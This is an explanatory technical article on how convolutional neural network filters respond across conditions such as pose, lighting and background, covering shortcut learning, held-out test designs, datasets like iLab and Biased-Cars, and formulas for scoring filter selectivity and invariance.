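# Context sensitivity of CNN filters: telling robust responses from condition-specific ones, and what this says about generalisation

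## What a filter's response can reveal about a network

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model used mainly on images. It consists largely of filters, which are small blocks of numbers that training adjusts until each one responds to some visual pattern. CNNs dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Transformers, a different architecture, have since taken over much of the field, but CNNs are still used in areas such as agriculture.

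A CNN that recognises cars may depend on filters that respond to a car in any pose and any light, on filters that respond to cars only in the poses found in the training images, or on filters that respond to asphalt. These networks can all get the same score on a standard accuracy test, but their accuracy differs when the conditions change. A condition is any property of the image that ought not to affect the label, such as pose, lighting or background (papers also call it a "nuisance variable").

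Researchers can test for this weakness by altering images and observing how the network's answers change, but *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) describes a limit of that approach. Earlier tests with image patches had shown that agricultural classifiers could exploit restricted regions of a picture, some architectures more than others, but had not shown which visual characteristics in those regions the networks had picked up. Finding that out requires measuring the responses inside the network.

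### From image to class score

A computer stores a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as a 32×32×3 block of numbers, with one layer each for red, green and blue. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course, applies a 5×5×3 filter to such an image. Starting in one corner, the network multiplies the filter's 75 numbers by the 75 image values beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is high where the patch of image matches the filter's pattern. The filter then moves one pixel along and the calculation repeats. A filter five pixels wide fits into a row of 32 at 32 − 5 + 1 = 28 places, so the results form a 28×28 grid, the feature map. Each number in the map is the filter's activation at that place.

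Six filters produce six maps, and a filter in the next layer takes all six as input, so it can respond to combinations of patterns. First-layer filters often detect edges and colour contrasts, while deeper ones tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced one car filter in InceptionV1, an image classifier, back to its inputs. The filter responds when earlier filters detect wheels at the bottom of its field and windows at the top.

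An activation function follows each convolution. It is usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Pooling then shrinks the map. Max pooling with a 2×2 window keeps only the largest number in each 2×2 block. In Li and colleagues' example, a map with the rows 1 1 2 4, 5 6 7 8, 3 2 1 0 and 1 2 3 4 becomes a map with the rows 6 8 and 3 4. If the pattern that produced the 6 moves by a pixel but stays within its block, the output does not change.

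Pooling makes the network less sensitive to small shifts of position, which is the condition the architecture handles best. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, placed handwritten digits in one of nine positions and kept some pairings of digit and position out of the training set. When they removed the pooling step at the end of the network, its recognition of digits in the withheld pairings fell to baseline. A standard CNN has no such built-in operation for changes of view. A car seen from the side is a different arrangement of pixels from a car seen from the front, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that one filter will respond to both, so a filter that does has acquired that response through training.

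Many CNNs end with global average pooling, which collapses each remaining map into a single number. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, write F for this pooled activation and give the score of class c as a weighted sum over all the filters:

S(c) = w₁(c)·F₁ + w₂(c)·F₂ + w₃(c)·F₃ + …

The weight w₁(c) determines how much filter 1 counts towards class c, and a negative weight counts against it. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The final layer therefore receives one number per filter for each image. That number does not indicate where in the image the filter responded, and it indicates little about how. For example, a 14×14 map with an activation of 1 at a quarter of its positions and zero elsewhere averages 0.25, as does a map with 0.25 everywhere. The pooled numbers form the penultimate layer, where researchers usually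 speak of units or neurons rather than filters.

### Three faults that go by the name of overfitting

A network is usually said to overfit when it does well on its training images and badly on others. At least three different faults fit that description.

On the traditional view, which *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) sums up, a network with more parameters than training examples can memorise each example and will then do poorly on new ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that CNNs have the capacity to memorise. They gave the photographs of CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, random labels and trained a small version of the Inception network on them. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network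 also reached 100% in training, but scored between 86% and 89% on the test set. A perfect training score is therefore not a sign of memorisation in itself, and the gap between training and test accuracy is the thing to watch. A purely memorising network's answers on new images seem to be largely accidental. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks which had fitted the same random labels agreed on the training images but differed substantially on unseen ones.

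A network may also rely on a spurious cue, a visual feature that occurs with the label in the training data but is not part of the labelled object. (A feature that is part of the object is a core feature.) *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives examples. Classifiers that recognise cows on grass fail on cows at the beach. A pneumonia detector identified which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token on the scan, and used this, together with the hospital's pneumonia rate, to make its predictions. It performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals. Besides backgrounds, spurious cues can come from texture, co-occurring objects and artefacts of image acquisition (*Inference Dynamics*, 2026).

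The remaining fault is a lack of variety in the training conditions. Madan and colleagues ask what happens if every training image of a Ford Thunderbird shows it from the front and every image of a Mitsubishi Lancer shows it from the side. A network could learn real features of the Thunderbird, such as its grille and headlights, and still have no way to recognise it from the side. Unlike a network that relies on grass to recognise cows, this one has learned features of the object itself, but too few of them.

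Developers normally check for overfitting by splitting the available images at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the other, called the validation set. This catches memorisation, since stored answers to particular images don't help with different ones, but it misses the other two faults because both parts share the collection's biases and gaps. If nearly all the cows in the collection stand on grass, nearly all those in the validation set will too, so a network that detects grass instead of cows will still score well. If the collection has no Thunderbird in profile, the validation set can't test whether the network recognises one.

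Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dataset in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each separate the classes, as the moons are smaller than the stars. All three rules work equally well on test images with the same regularities. The plain, non-convolutional network they trained used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the class.

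D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two situations in which a network may rely on a spurious cue. Sometimes the cue carries information that the object does not. In one set of skin-lesion photographs, doctors had inked markings around the lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps on evidence that no photograph shows. The most accurate classifier for such data has to use the ink, so the wrong network scores higher on validation data. In many other tasks the object alone would suffice, and a network that uses it scores the same as one that relies on the cue. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out scores. They trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. These networks performed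 equally well on held-out data but behaved differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses.

Such tests need out-of-distribution images, which show pairings of category and condition that were left out of training. In-distribution images show pairings that training covered. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) uses a simple form of this comparison. It planted artificial cues in the training data, then tested each network with and without the cues. A large drop in score when the cues are removed suggests that the network relies on them.

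### Three filters that respond to cars

The same comparison works for a single filter. Madan and colleagues arrange their images in a combinations grid, with categories as rows and conditions as columns, and record a filter's average activation for each cell on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the categories are car, bus and plane and the conditions are three views. Three invented filters, A, B and C, might give these averages:

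| Filter | Category | Front | Side | Rear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Car | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| A | Bus, plane | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | Car | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | Bus, plane | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | Car | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | Bus, plane | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Filter A is robust, meaning it responds to its preferred object under all the conditions tested. Its activation falls from 0.9 to 0.7 as the car turns away, but its weakest response to a car is still far above its strongest response to anything else. Madan and colleagues found that networks with more selective and more invariant units did better on pairings missing from their training.

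Filter B is condition-specific because it responds only to cars, and only when they are seen from the front. In the middle of a network, view-specific filters like this can be useful because later layers can combine them into a robust filter. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1, where some units detect dog heads facing left and others detect dog heads facing right. These units belong to two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other across several layers and then feed units that respond to both orientations. A front-view filter becomes a problem when no filter covers the other views and the class score depends on the front-view filter alone.

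Filter C is a condition detector. Its three rows are identical, so its response carries information only about the view, not the category. If the columns stood for road, field and runway, the same numbers would describe a road detector. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, found real examples among the units just before the class scores, including one that responds to fingers and contributes to the class "band aid", and one that responds to flowers and contributes to "butterfly". Condition detectors also have legitimate uses. When Madan and colleagues trained networks to name both the object and the viewpoint, with all the convolutional layers shared between the two tasks, about half the units in the last of these layers specialised in viewpoint.

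Real filters often respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so a grid containing only vehicles would not show its responses to cats.

### Why biased data cannot tell them apart

Now suppose the training set contains only cars from the front, buses from the side and planes from the rear. These cover three of the nine cells in the grid. The table shows each filter's activation in those three cells and in two of the cells missing from training.

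| Filter | Car, front (in training) | Bus, side (in training) | Plane, rear (in training) | Car, side (new) | Bus, front (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

On the training cells, all three filters look like car detectors, with a high activation for the car and a low one for the bus and the plane. A, the robust filter, looks the worst because its gap between car and non-car is only 0.7, compared with 0.9 for B and 0.8 for C. To separate the car score from the others as much as B does, A would need a weight about 1.3 times as large. Many training procedures penalise large weights, so training on these images would, if anything, favour B. A validation set from the same source would contain only the same three pairings, however many images it had, so telling the filters apart requires data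 from the six empty cells.

With each filter's threshold set halfway between its car and non-car readings, at 0.5 or 0.55, filter A detects the car from the side with a response of 0.8. B and C miss it, both giving 0.1, exactly what they gave for the bus in training. For the bus from the front, A and B correctly stay low, while C gives 0.9 and raises a false alarm. Over the full grid, A is correct in all nine cells, B in seven and C in five. B's score overstates how well it detects cars, since six of the nine cells contain no car and B misses two of the three that do.

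Both new cells are necessary for the diagnosis. The side view of the car separates A from B and C, which are both at 0.1. Someone who tested only on cars would mistake C for a car filter that needs more views, when it does not respond to cars as such.

Factors other than the labels influence which of the three a real network ends up with. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that vision networks can rely on a non-core feature more than its predictive value warrants, for instance because the feature takes up more of the image, and that greater depth amplifies this bias. D'Amour and colleagues showed that the random seed also affects the outcome.

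A large network may well contain all three kinds of filter. Suppose the car score is the sum of A, B and C. In training, the car scores 2.8 and the bus and the plane score 0.4 each, so a threshold halfway between these scores is 1.6. The car from the side then scores 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.0, and the network misses it. The bus from the front scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.2, more than the car, even though filter A responds correctly to both.

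## Choosing test images that change one condition at a time

Most existing image collections don't let researchers choose which pairings of category and condition they contain. To create the missing pairings, researchers photograph objects on machinery, render 3D models or edit photographs. All of these methods can change something besides the condition under test, and the effect of that unintended change can be mistaken for a property of the filter.

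### Filling the grid and holding out cells

The tester first lists the conditions that the network will meet in use. For a roadside camera, these might include the angle of the car, the time of day and the road surface. One condition supplies the columns of the combinations grid, and the tester must decide how to handle the rest. Holding them constant gives a clean comparison, but the result may apply only to the chosen settings, such as grey cars at noon. Varying them at random within every cell makes the result more general, provided each cell has enough images for the variation to average out. The tester can also include every combination. Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, rendered ten car models in ten orientations, with three camera elevations, ten body colours, five locations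 and three times of day. That makes 450 images for each pairing of model and orientation, and 45,000 in all.

A tester who also trains the network then holds out some cells. Madan and colleagues pick one cell from each row and each column, keep these out of all training, and test every network on them. They draw the training cells from the rest, again with equal numbers per row and column. Every category and view still occurs in training, so only the pairings in the test are new. If training included no Thunderbirds from any side, the network could not classify one, and its failure would not be evidence about viewpoint.

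The number of training images stays constant too. Madan and colleagues' car dataset has five models and five views, so holding out five of the 25 model-view cells leaves 20 for training. The training set always contains 3,400 images, so a network trained on all 20 cells gets 170 images from each, while one trained on only five would get 680 from each. If the total grew with the number of cells, any improvement could come from the extra images rather than the extra variety.

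Sakai and colleagues define data diversity as the number of training cells divided by the number of cells in the grid. They nest their training sets, so every cell in a less diverse set also appears in the more diverse ones. Otherwise, a difference between two networks might be due to which cells each was trained on rather than how many. They count every cell outside training as out-of-distribution, so the test cells change whenever the training cells do. Madan and colleagues avoid this by using a fixed test set.

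Raising data diversity shows each category from more views and also makes the view less useful as a cue to the category. If training covers just one cell per row and column, as in the earlier example of cars from the front and buses from the side, the view alone identifies the category, which makes it a perfect spurious cue. With two cells per row and column, each view is shared by two categories, and with four cells, by four. Sakai and colleagues, whose least diverse sets have two conditions per category, point out that a bias in orientation or lighting need not create a spurious correlation. The one-cell design is a poor choice for studying missing views because it makes their effect hard to separate from that of the spurious cue.

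More training cells can also bring the trained views closer to the held-out one. To check whether this explained their results, Madan and colleagues started with the training views nearest the held-out ones, then added views that were progressively farther away. Accuracy on the held-out pairings still rose.

Once the grid is full, the tester runs every image through the network and records each filter's activation. Madan and colleagues divide each filter's activations by its highest activation on any image, average them within each cell, and then rescale the grid so its lowest cell is 0 and its highest is 1. This puts all filters on the same scale but hides how much each one varied before the rescaling. A filter whose averages all lie between 0.50 and 0.52 gets the same range as one whose averages run from 0 to 0.9, so the averages from before the rescaling are worth keeping.

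When somebody else trained the network, the tester often doesn't know which pairings were in the training data. The grid still shows where a filter responds, but the tester has to guess which cells are in-distribution and which are out-of-distribution.

### Photographs of real objects

For *iLab-20M*, Borji, Izadi and Itti (2016) placed 704 toy vehicles on a turntable under an arch of eleven cameras. They photographed each toy on each of its backgrounds at eight rotations, under five lighting conditions and at three focus settings. This produced 1,320 images per toy and background, and nearly 22 million in total. The turntable and camera positions determine the pose, so it doesn't have to be estimated from the image, and every toy appears at the same angles.

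Madan and colleagues used six vehicle categories and six viewing angles from iLab-2M, a subset of a larger image collection. According to Leksut's *iLab-2M*, the subset has 30 poses but only one lighting condition and one focus setting, with random crops and scales added. No toy appears in more than one of its training, validation and test sets, so a network can't succeed on the test toys by memorising them. Sakai and colleagues describe iLab-2M as varying in lighting and focus, but by Leksut's account this is true of the parent collection and not the subset. A tester who relied on their description would wrongly conclude that filters had withstood changes in lighting. Leksut offers a separate version, iLab-2M-Light, with all five lighting conditions.

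Borji and colleagues lit each toy with one of four bulbs or with all four, and set the camera's exposure to 450 for a single bulb and 125 for all four. Going from one bulb to four therefore changes the exposure setting as well as the light. Comparing images lit by different single bulbs avoids this problem because the exposure setting stays the same.

Sakai and colleagues' MiscGoods-Illuminations dataset varies the lighting. A camera on a robot arm photographed five household items (a stuffed dolphin, a stuffed whale, a metal basket, an imitation plant and a cup) under ceiling lights and under a white, red, green or blue spotlight. Each item had two placements, 20 rotations and five camera angles, which gives 200 images of each item under each lighting condition. The spotlight always stood 23 centimetres in front of the object, so switching between its settings changes the colour of the light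 but hardly affects where the shadows fall. Switching between the iLab bulbs moves the shadows but hardly changes the colour, so a filter that passes one of these lighting tests may well fail the other. MiscGoods also has only one object per category, so a filter that responds to the cup in all five lights may be responding to that particular cup rather than to cups in general.

Video is an easy source of images that differ only slightly. In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (2009), Goodfellow, Le and colleagues filmed natural scenes at 60 frames per second and compared a unit's response to a patch of one frame with its responses to the same patch up to five frames earlier or later, about a twelfth of a second. This suits early layers, where a large jump in viewpoint would change a unit's entire input. As a check, they repeated the comparison with artificial striped patterns, which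 they could shift or rotate exactly. The two tests agreed well for sideways movement but less closely for rotation, and they note that turning the camera by hand had introduced small amounts of other movement.

### Rendered scenes

A renderer lets researchers control nearly everything in an image. Madan and colleagues' Biased-Cars dataset contains 15,000 images of five car models in a simulated city. The views cover a quarter-turn from front to side, divided into five ranges of 18 degrees. For each combination of model and viewing range, the software varies the paint, the camera's height and distance, the lighting, the buildings and the street clutter, and sometimes hides part of the car behind other objects. It also simulates how light physically travels, because earlier work had found that networks trained on such images transfer better to photographs.

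By contrast, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) held almost everything constant in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*. They rendered 50 aeroplanes and 50 cars from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models, under fixed lighting, centred and fully in frame. The rows of their grid are individual objects, such as one particular airliner. Some objects appear in training from every orientation and others only from a narrow range. Describing an orientation in space takes three angles, so a few columns are not enough. They instead divide the range of each angle into steps and measure accuracy separately in each small block of orientations, because an average over all unseen orientations would hide which ones the network can handle.

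| Images | Varied on purpose | Fixed or missing |
|---|---|---|
| iLab-2M | 30 poses, many toys per category, crops and scales | One lighting condition; backgrounds suit the category |
| MiscGoods-Illuminations | Five lighting conditions, 40 object poses, five camera angles | One object per category |
| Natural video | Small shifts and turns | Large changes of view |
| Biased-Cars | View, distance, paint, lighting, background, clutter | Five car models; no rear views in the grid |
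| ShapeNet renders | Orientation about all three axes | Lighting and position |

*What Do Deep CNNs Learn About Objects?* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2015) used renders for training instead of testing. The study took AlexNet, an eight-layer CNN trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, and trained simple classifiers on the activations of its last hidden layer. The training images were rendered objects with different textures and backgrounds, and the test images were real photographs. Peng and colleagues reasoned that if the layer responds to a cat without fur texture as it does to a normal cat, a classifier should learn equally well from either. As predicted, the results were similar. Average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 100%, was 28.9% with realistic colour and texture everywhere and 30.1% with plain grey objects on white. Using half as many 3D models lowered it from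 28.9% to 23.5%, so variety of shape mattered more than surface detail.

For pose, Peng and colleagues switched to real photographs. Leaving either front or side views out of the classifiers' training reduced performance by less than 2%. This is limited evidence of invariance, because only the classifiers had missed those views. AlexNet had already been trained on ImageNet and had presumably seen many of the objects from both angles. The classifiers also used the whole layer at once, so the result doesn't show whether any single filter was robust.

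A low activation on a rendered image may mean only that the filter responds poorly to renders. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) show how to rule this out in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects without backgrounds, upright and rotated, and asked people and networks to choose between two names for each. Five vision networks, including CNNs and transformers, averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones (guessing would give 50%). People with unlimited time got 98.9% of the rotated objects right. Ollikka and colleagues then tested the networks on renders turned by only ten degrees, and every network scored above 91%. The networks could recognise rendered objects, so the rotation caused the drop.

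Their 67.1% still depends on how they picked the poses. They chose 45 of the 96 rotated images because another network, EfficientNet, had misidentified them. The five networks averaged 54.2% on these and 80.0% on the other 51. EfficientNet failed on about 14.5% of random poses in earlier work, and weighting the two averages by that rate would give an overall average of roughly 76%. Even in 2024, not every model had this weakness. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which handles both text and images, scored 97.7% on the rotated objects.

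### Swapping the background

Backgrounds are the easiest condition to edit in existing photographs, since a tester can cut the object out and paste it somewhere else. The cutting and pasting leaves traces, though, and a network may react to these. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a set of test images that separates the two effects. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and made several versions of each image. These are the scores of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, after training on all of ImageNet or on the nine classes alone:

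| Test set | Object | Background | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with strips of background | Unchanged | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Mixed-Same | Cut out and pasted | From the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | Cut out and pasted | From a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

Mixed-Same images have the same rough edges as Mixed-Rand images, but their backgrounds still suit the object, so comparing the two sets shows the effect of changing the background's class. From Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand, accuracy falls by 6.0 points for the ImageNet network and 14.3 for the other. Comparing only Original with Mixed-Rand would make the two networks seem about equally dependent on backgrounds, because their total drops are 19.9 and 20.7 points. The ImageNet network loses 13.9 of its 19.9 points between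 Original and Mixed-Same, before the background's class changes. The same comparison works for a single filter if the tester records its activation instead of the network's accuracy.

The worst case is hard to infer from these averages. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class instead of the object's.

Removing an object cleanly is as hard as pasting one in, because the size of the hole is a clue to the object's class. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on background-only images, where guessing gives 11%, probably because the covered area revealed the object's dimensions. Xiao and colleagues filled the hole with strips of background. They deliberately avoided inpainting, in which a trained model generates the missing part, since such a model might have learned that insects sit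 on flowers and put an insect in the hole.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) used inpainting to remove objects from images. Automatic removal had often left repeated textures, impossible structures or parts of the object, so they selected each region by hand, repeated the inpainting where necessary and kept only the backgrounds that passed inspection. They note that recent generative and inpainting pipelines produce more varied contexts but lack fine control over how unrelated an object and its background are.

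Bersch and colleagues' own dataset, ImageNet-OOC1k, supplies that control. They treat two classes as close when their final-layer weights are similar on average across ten classifiers. They pasted objects onto 260 backgrounds, choosing objects at every distance from each background's original class, which made 953,862 images. In all 35 models they tested, including CNNs, accuracy fell steadily with distance, by 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant pairings. On backgrounds with no object, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time, whereas random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

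Bersch and colleagues also checked whether something other than the mismatch caused the decline. Of 18 properties, including the object's size, position and outline, none had a correlation with distance above 0.027. Accounting for brightness and colour jumps at the object's edge made almost no difference. The choice of objects did matter. Once they allowed for some cutouts being harder to recognise than others, the average decline shrank from 14.5 points to 9.9. A tester can avoid most of this problem by using the same objects in every column. A pasted object may still clash visually with a particular scene, and they say they can't fully separate such clashes from the mismatch in meaning.

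### What a new pose changes besides the pose

A car seen from the front takes up less of the picture than the same car seen from the side at the same distance, which can mislead a tester who averages a filter's activation over all positions. Suppose a filter has a 14×14 map and gives 1 wherever there is car and 0 elsewhere. If the car covers 56 of the 196 positions from the side and 28 from the front, the average falls from 0.29 to 0.14. The filter appears to lose half its response, though it detects the car perfectly in both views. The tester can catch this error by also recording the maximum, which is 1 for both views.

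Turning an object also hides parts of it. Ollikka and colleagues looked at the images that people misjudged after seeing them for 40 milliseconds. In many of them, the object's long axis pointed towards the viewer, as with a violin seen end-on, or its most informative part was hidden, such as the face of a watch. A filter that detects watch faces should not respond when the watch lies face down. Before calling a filter condition-specific, the tester should check that the part it detects is visible in the images where it doesn't respond. Rotating the picture itself is a useful comparison because it changes the orientation without hiding any parts.

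A held-out view of a symmetrical object can also closely resemble a view the network was trained on. The left side of a car or aeroplane is nearly a mirror image of the right, and an aeroplane has much the same outline from above as from below. To rule out symmetry as the cause of their results, Cooper and colleagues repeated their experiments with asymmetrical objects, modelled on those that psychologists use to study mental rotation. Animals and people pose the opposite problem, because their limbs move and the same viewpoint can produce quite different pictures. Madan and colleagues restricted their study to rigid objects, which avoids this problem.

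### Conditions missing from the list

A grid of categories and views can't isolate the influence of a condition that changes along with the category. Borji and colleagues photographed their toys in suitable surroundings, with cars on roads, trains on rails and boats on water. Suppose a filter responds only to water. It will be active across the whole boat row, whatever the angle, and inactive in every other row, so it will look more robust than many filters that do respond to boats. Testing it on held-out cells won't expose the problem, because the held-out boats are on water too.

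A filter that seems to respond to boats may be responding to the water behind them. The original collection can be used to check this, because Borji and colleagues also photographed every toy on seven plain coloured backgrounds. If the filter's response to boats disappears on plain red, the water was causing it.

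## Scoring how selective and how invariant a filter is

The last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a small and widely used CNN, has 512 filters, so checking them all means judging 512 combinations grids. Researchers usually reduce each grid to one or two numbers. Several formulas do this, and they can give completely different scores for the same filter, often because they treat weak responses differently.

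Weak responses complicate the measurement of invariance. A filter that never responds, or that gives the same output for every image, is unaffected by pose or lighting but doesn't help the network recognise anything. A useful measure has to exclude such filters or give them a poor score.

### Firing rates around the best inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues count a unit as firing when its activation h exceeds a threshold t. (Some of their units signalled a pattern with a low value, and for these they reversed the sign of h first.) They then compare two firing rates:

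score = L / G

G, the global rate, is the share of random inputs on which the unit fires. L, the local rate, is the share of transformed versions of the unit's most exciting inputs on which it fires. Each unit has its own firing threshold t, chosen so that G is 0.01. A unit that fires on every transformed version has L = 1 and scores L / G = 1 / 0.01 = 100, the maximum. A unit that fires no more often on these versions than on random inputs scores 1.

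They applied the measure to a convolutional deep belief network, an early relative of today's CNNs that learns from unlabelled images:

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Striped patterns, shifted | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Striped patterns, rotated | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, sideways movement | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video, rotation in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

With G at 0.01, a score of 19.3 means that the second-layer units fired on about 19% of the video frames around their best inputs. The second layer looks much more invariant on the stripes than on the video, and on stripes alone it would seem almost completely invariant to shifts.

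Moving to a deeper layer raised the score most for rotation in depth, by about 80%. Some of the improvement may come simply from window size, since first-layer units take in patches 11 pixels wide and second-layer units take in patches 31 pixels wide. A pattern can move further before it leaves the larger window.

Stacked autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input and have no convolution or pooling, scored only modestly higher with three layers than with one. The deeper ones lost a little invariance to sideways movement and gained more invariance to rotation. Penalties on large weights and frequent activity made more difference than depth. One-layer autoencoders scored 25.88 without any penalty and 32.41 with the best combination of penalties.

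The 1% rule ensures that a unit fires rarely, but not that it is selective for a category. Filter B, the invented filter that responds only to cars seen from the front, could get a high score on these videos because a car hardly turns in a twelfth of a second. Filter C, which responds to anything seen from the front, could do just as well. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to score units by how much information they carried about object categories, but none of their networks gave good results.

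### Selectivity and invariance from the grid

Madan and colleagues do use the categories, which form the rows of their combinations grid. The preferred category is the row with the largest sum. Let P be the average of the cells in that row, R the average of all the cells in the other rows, and M and m the highest and lowest cells in the preferred row. Then:

selectivity = (P − R) / (P + R)

invariance = 1 − (M − m)

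combined score = √(selectivity × invariance)

The combined score is the geometric mean of the selectivity and invariance scores, so a filter that scores 0 on either gets 0 overall.

For filter A, the robust car filter, the car row contains 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and every other cell is 0.2. P is therefore 0.8 and R is 0.2, so the selectivity is 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6. The invariance is 1 − (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.8, and the combined score is √0.48 = 0.69.

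Because their networks name the viewpoint as well as the object, Madan and colleagues also swap rows and columns to measure selectivity for a view and invariance to category. Whichever selectivity is higher decides whether a unit counts as a category unit or a viewpoint unit, and its combined score comes from that version of the formulas. The three invented filters score as follows:

| Filter | Selectivity for category | Selectivity for view | Invariance | Combined score |
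|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.80 (to view) | 0.69 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 (to either) | 0.24 |
| C | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 (to category) | 0.89 |

A and B have the same selectivity for category, although B responds to cars in only one view. B's average is 0.4 for cars and 0.1 for everything else, and the formula depends only on the ratio between the two. The invariance score separates A from B. B's selectivity for category also equals its selectivity for viewpoint, because its only high cell stands out from its row exactly as much as from its column. The rule assigns ties to the viewpoint group, but B's combined score is 0.24 either way.

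C, the condition detector, gets the best score of the three. That is reasonable in a network that has to name the view, because C detects front views extremely well. But if its output feeds the car score, it raises a false alarm for every bus seen from the front. Averaging the combined scores of all filters would therefore rate a layer full of C-type filters above a layer full of A-type filters. Madan and colleagues avoid this by reporting category units and viewpoint units separately. For a network that only names objects, computing the category version of the score for every filter is simpler and gives C a score of 0.

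These figures use the grids without rescaling. The rescaling that Madan and colleagues apply would change the combined scores of A, B and C to 0.85, 0 and 1. The three filters would keep the same order, but a filter that averages 0.52 for cars in every view and 0.50 for everything else would rise from 0.14 to a perfect score.

### Comparing responses before and after a change

Another approach is to compare each image with a transformed version of itself. Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, do this for changes such as blur, noise and rotation. Let f(x) be the unit's activation on image x, divided by its highest activation on any image, and let T(x) be the transformed image. The invariance for that image is:

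h(x) = 1 − |f(T(x)) − f(x)| / (f(T(x)) + f(x))

For an image x and its transformed version T(x), h(x) is 1 if the unit's activation f is the same for both and 0 if the unit responds to only one of them. A unit's score is the average of h(x) over the images for which f(x) or f(T(x)) exceeds a threshold τ.

Jang and colleagues chose the threshold τ by ablation. For each candidate value, they set every inactive unit to zero on each image and measured the loss in accuracy. They took the highest threshold that reduced accuracy by only about 1%, which was 0.1 for a network trained on faces and 0.05 for one trained on ImageNet. When they silenced the active units instead, accuracy became very low but stayed slightly above chance. They used the same method to test the 1% firing rule of Goodfellow and colleagues, and found that even a 20% cut-off excluded units that contributed significantly to accuracy.

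The choice of threshold can change whether a filter is judged invariant. Suppose each cell of the invented grids is a single image, and the transformation turns the vehicle from front to side. Filter B's response to the car falls from 1.0 to 0.1, so h is 1 − 0.9/1.1 = 0.18. Its response to the bus and the plane stays at 0.1. With τ at 0.1, these two images are excluded because their responses don't exceed the threshold, and B scores 0.18. Lowering τ to 0.05 includes them, each with a perfect 1, and raises B's score to 0.73. Jang and colleagues used both thresholds, though for different networks.

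Taking the absolute value also discards the direction of the change. Jang and colleagues therefore compute a second, signed score, in which +1 means that the unit responds only to transformed images and −1 that it responds only to the originals. The signed score helps to identify units that specialise in one kind of image, but it can't replace the unsigned score, because a unit whose response rises on half its images and falls equally on the rest would average zero and look unaffected.

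Cooper and colleagues apply the same ratio to sets of orientations instead of pairs of images. For each unit and each object, let Φ(trained) be the unit's average activation over the orientations in which training showed the object, and Φ(new) its average over a set of new orientations. The score is:

δ = 1 − |Φ(new) − Φ(trained)| / (Φ(new) + Φ(trained))

They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of activity across all units and images, and both averages must reach it. They then average δ over every unit-object pair that qualifies.

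Jang and colleagues require only one of the two images to pass the threshold. Requiring both averages to pass makes a large difference to a layer's score. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the training images showed the car only from the front, so the side and rear views are new. A's averages are 0.9 and 0.75, which give it a score of 0.91. B and C both fall to 0.1 in the new views, so they drop out, and a layer of A, B and C also scores 0.91. If one average were enough, B would contribute 0.18 and C 0.20, and the layer would score 0.43.

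As Cooper and colleagues note, the formula gives a low δ to a neuron that fires for only one of the two sets, but the threshold removes that neuron if its weaker average is below it. The result is therefore better read as the invariance of the units that remain active than of the whole layer. It should be reported with the number of pairings that qualified, since one robust filter among a hundred condition-specific ones could produce a high score on its own.

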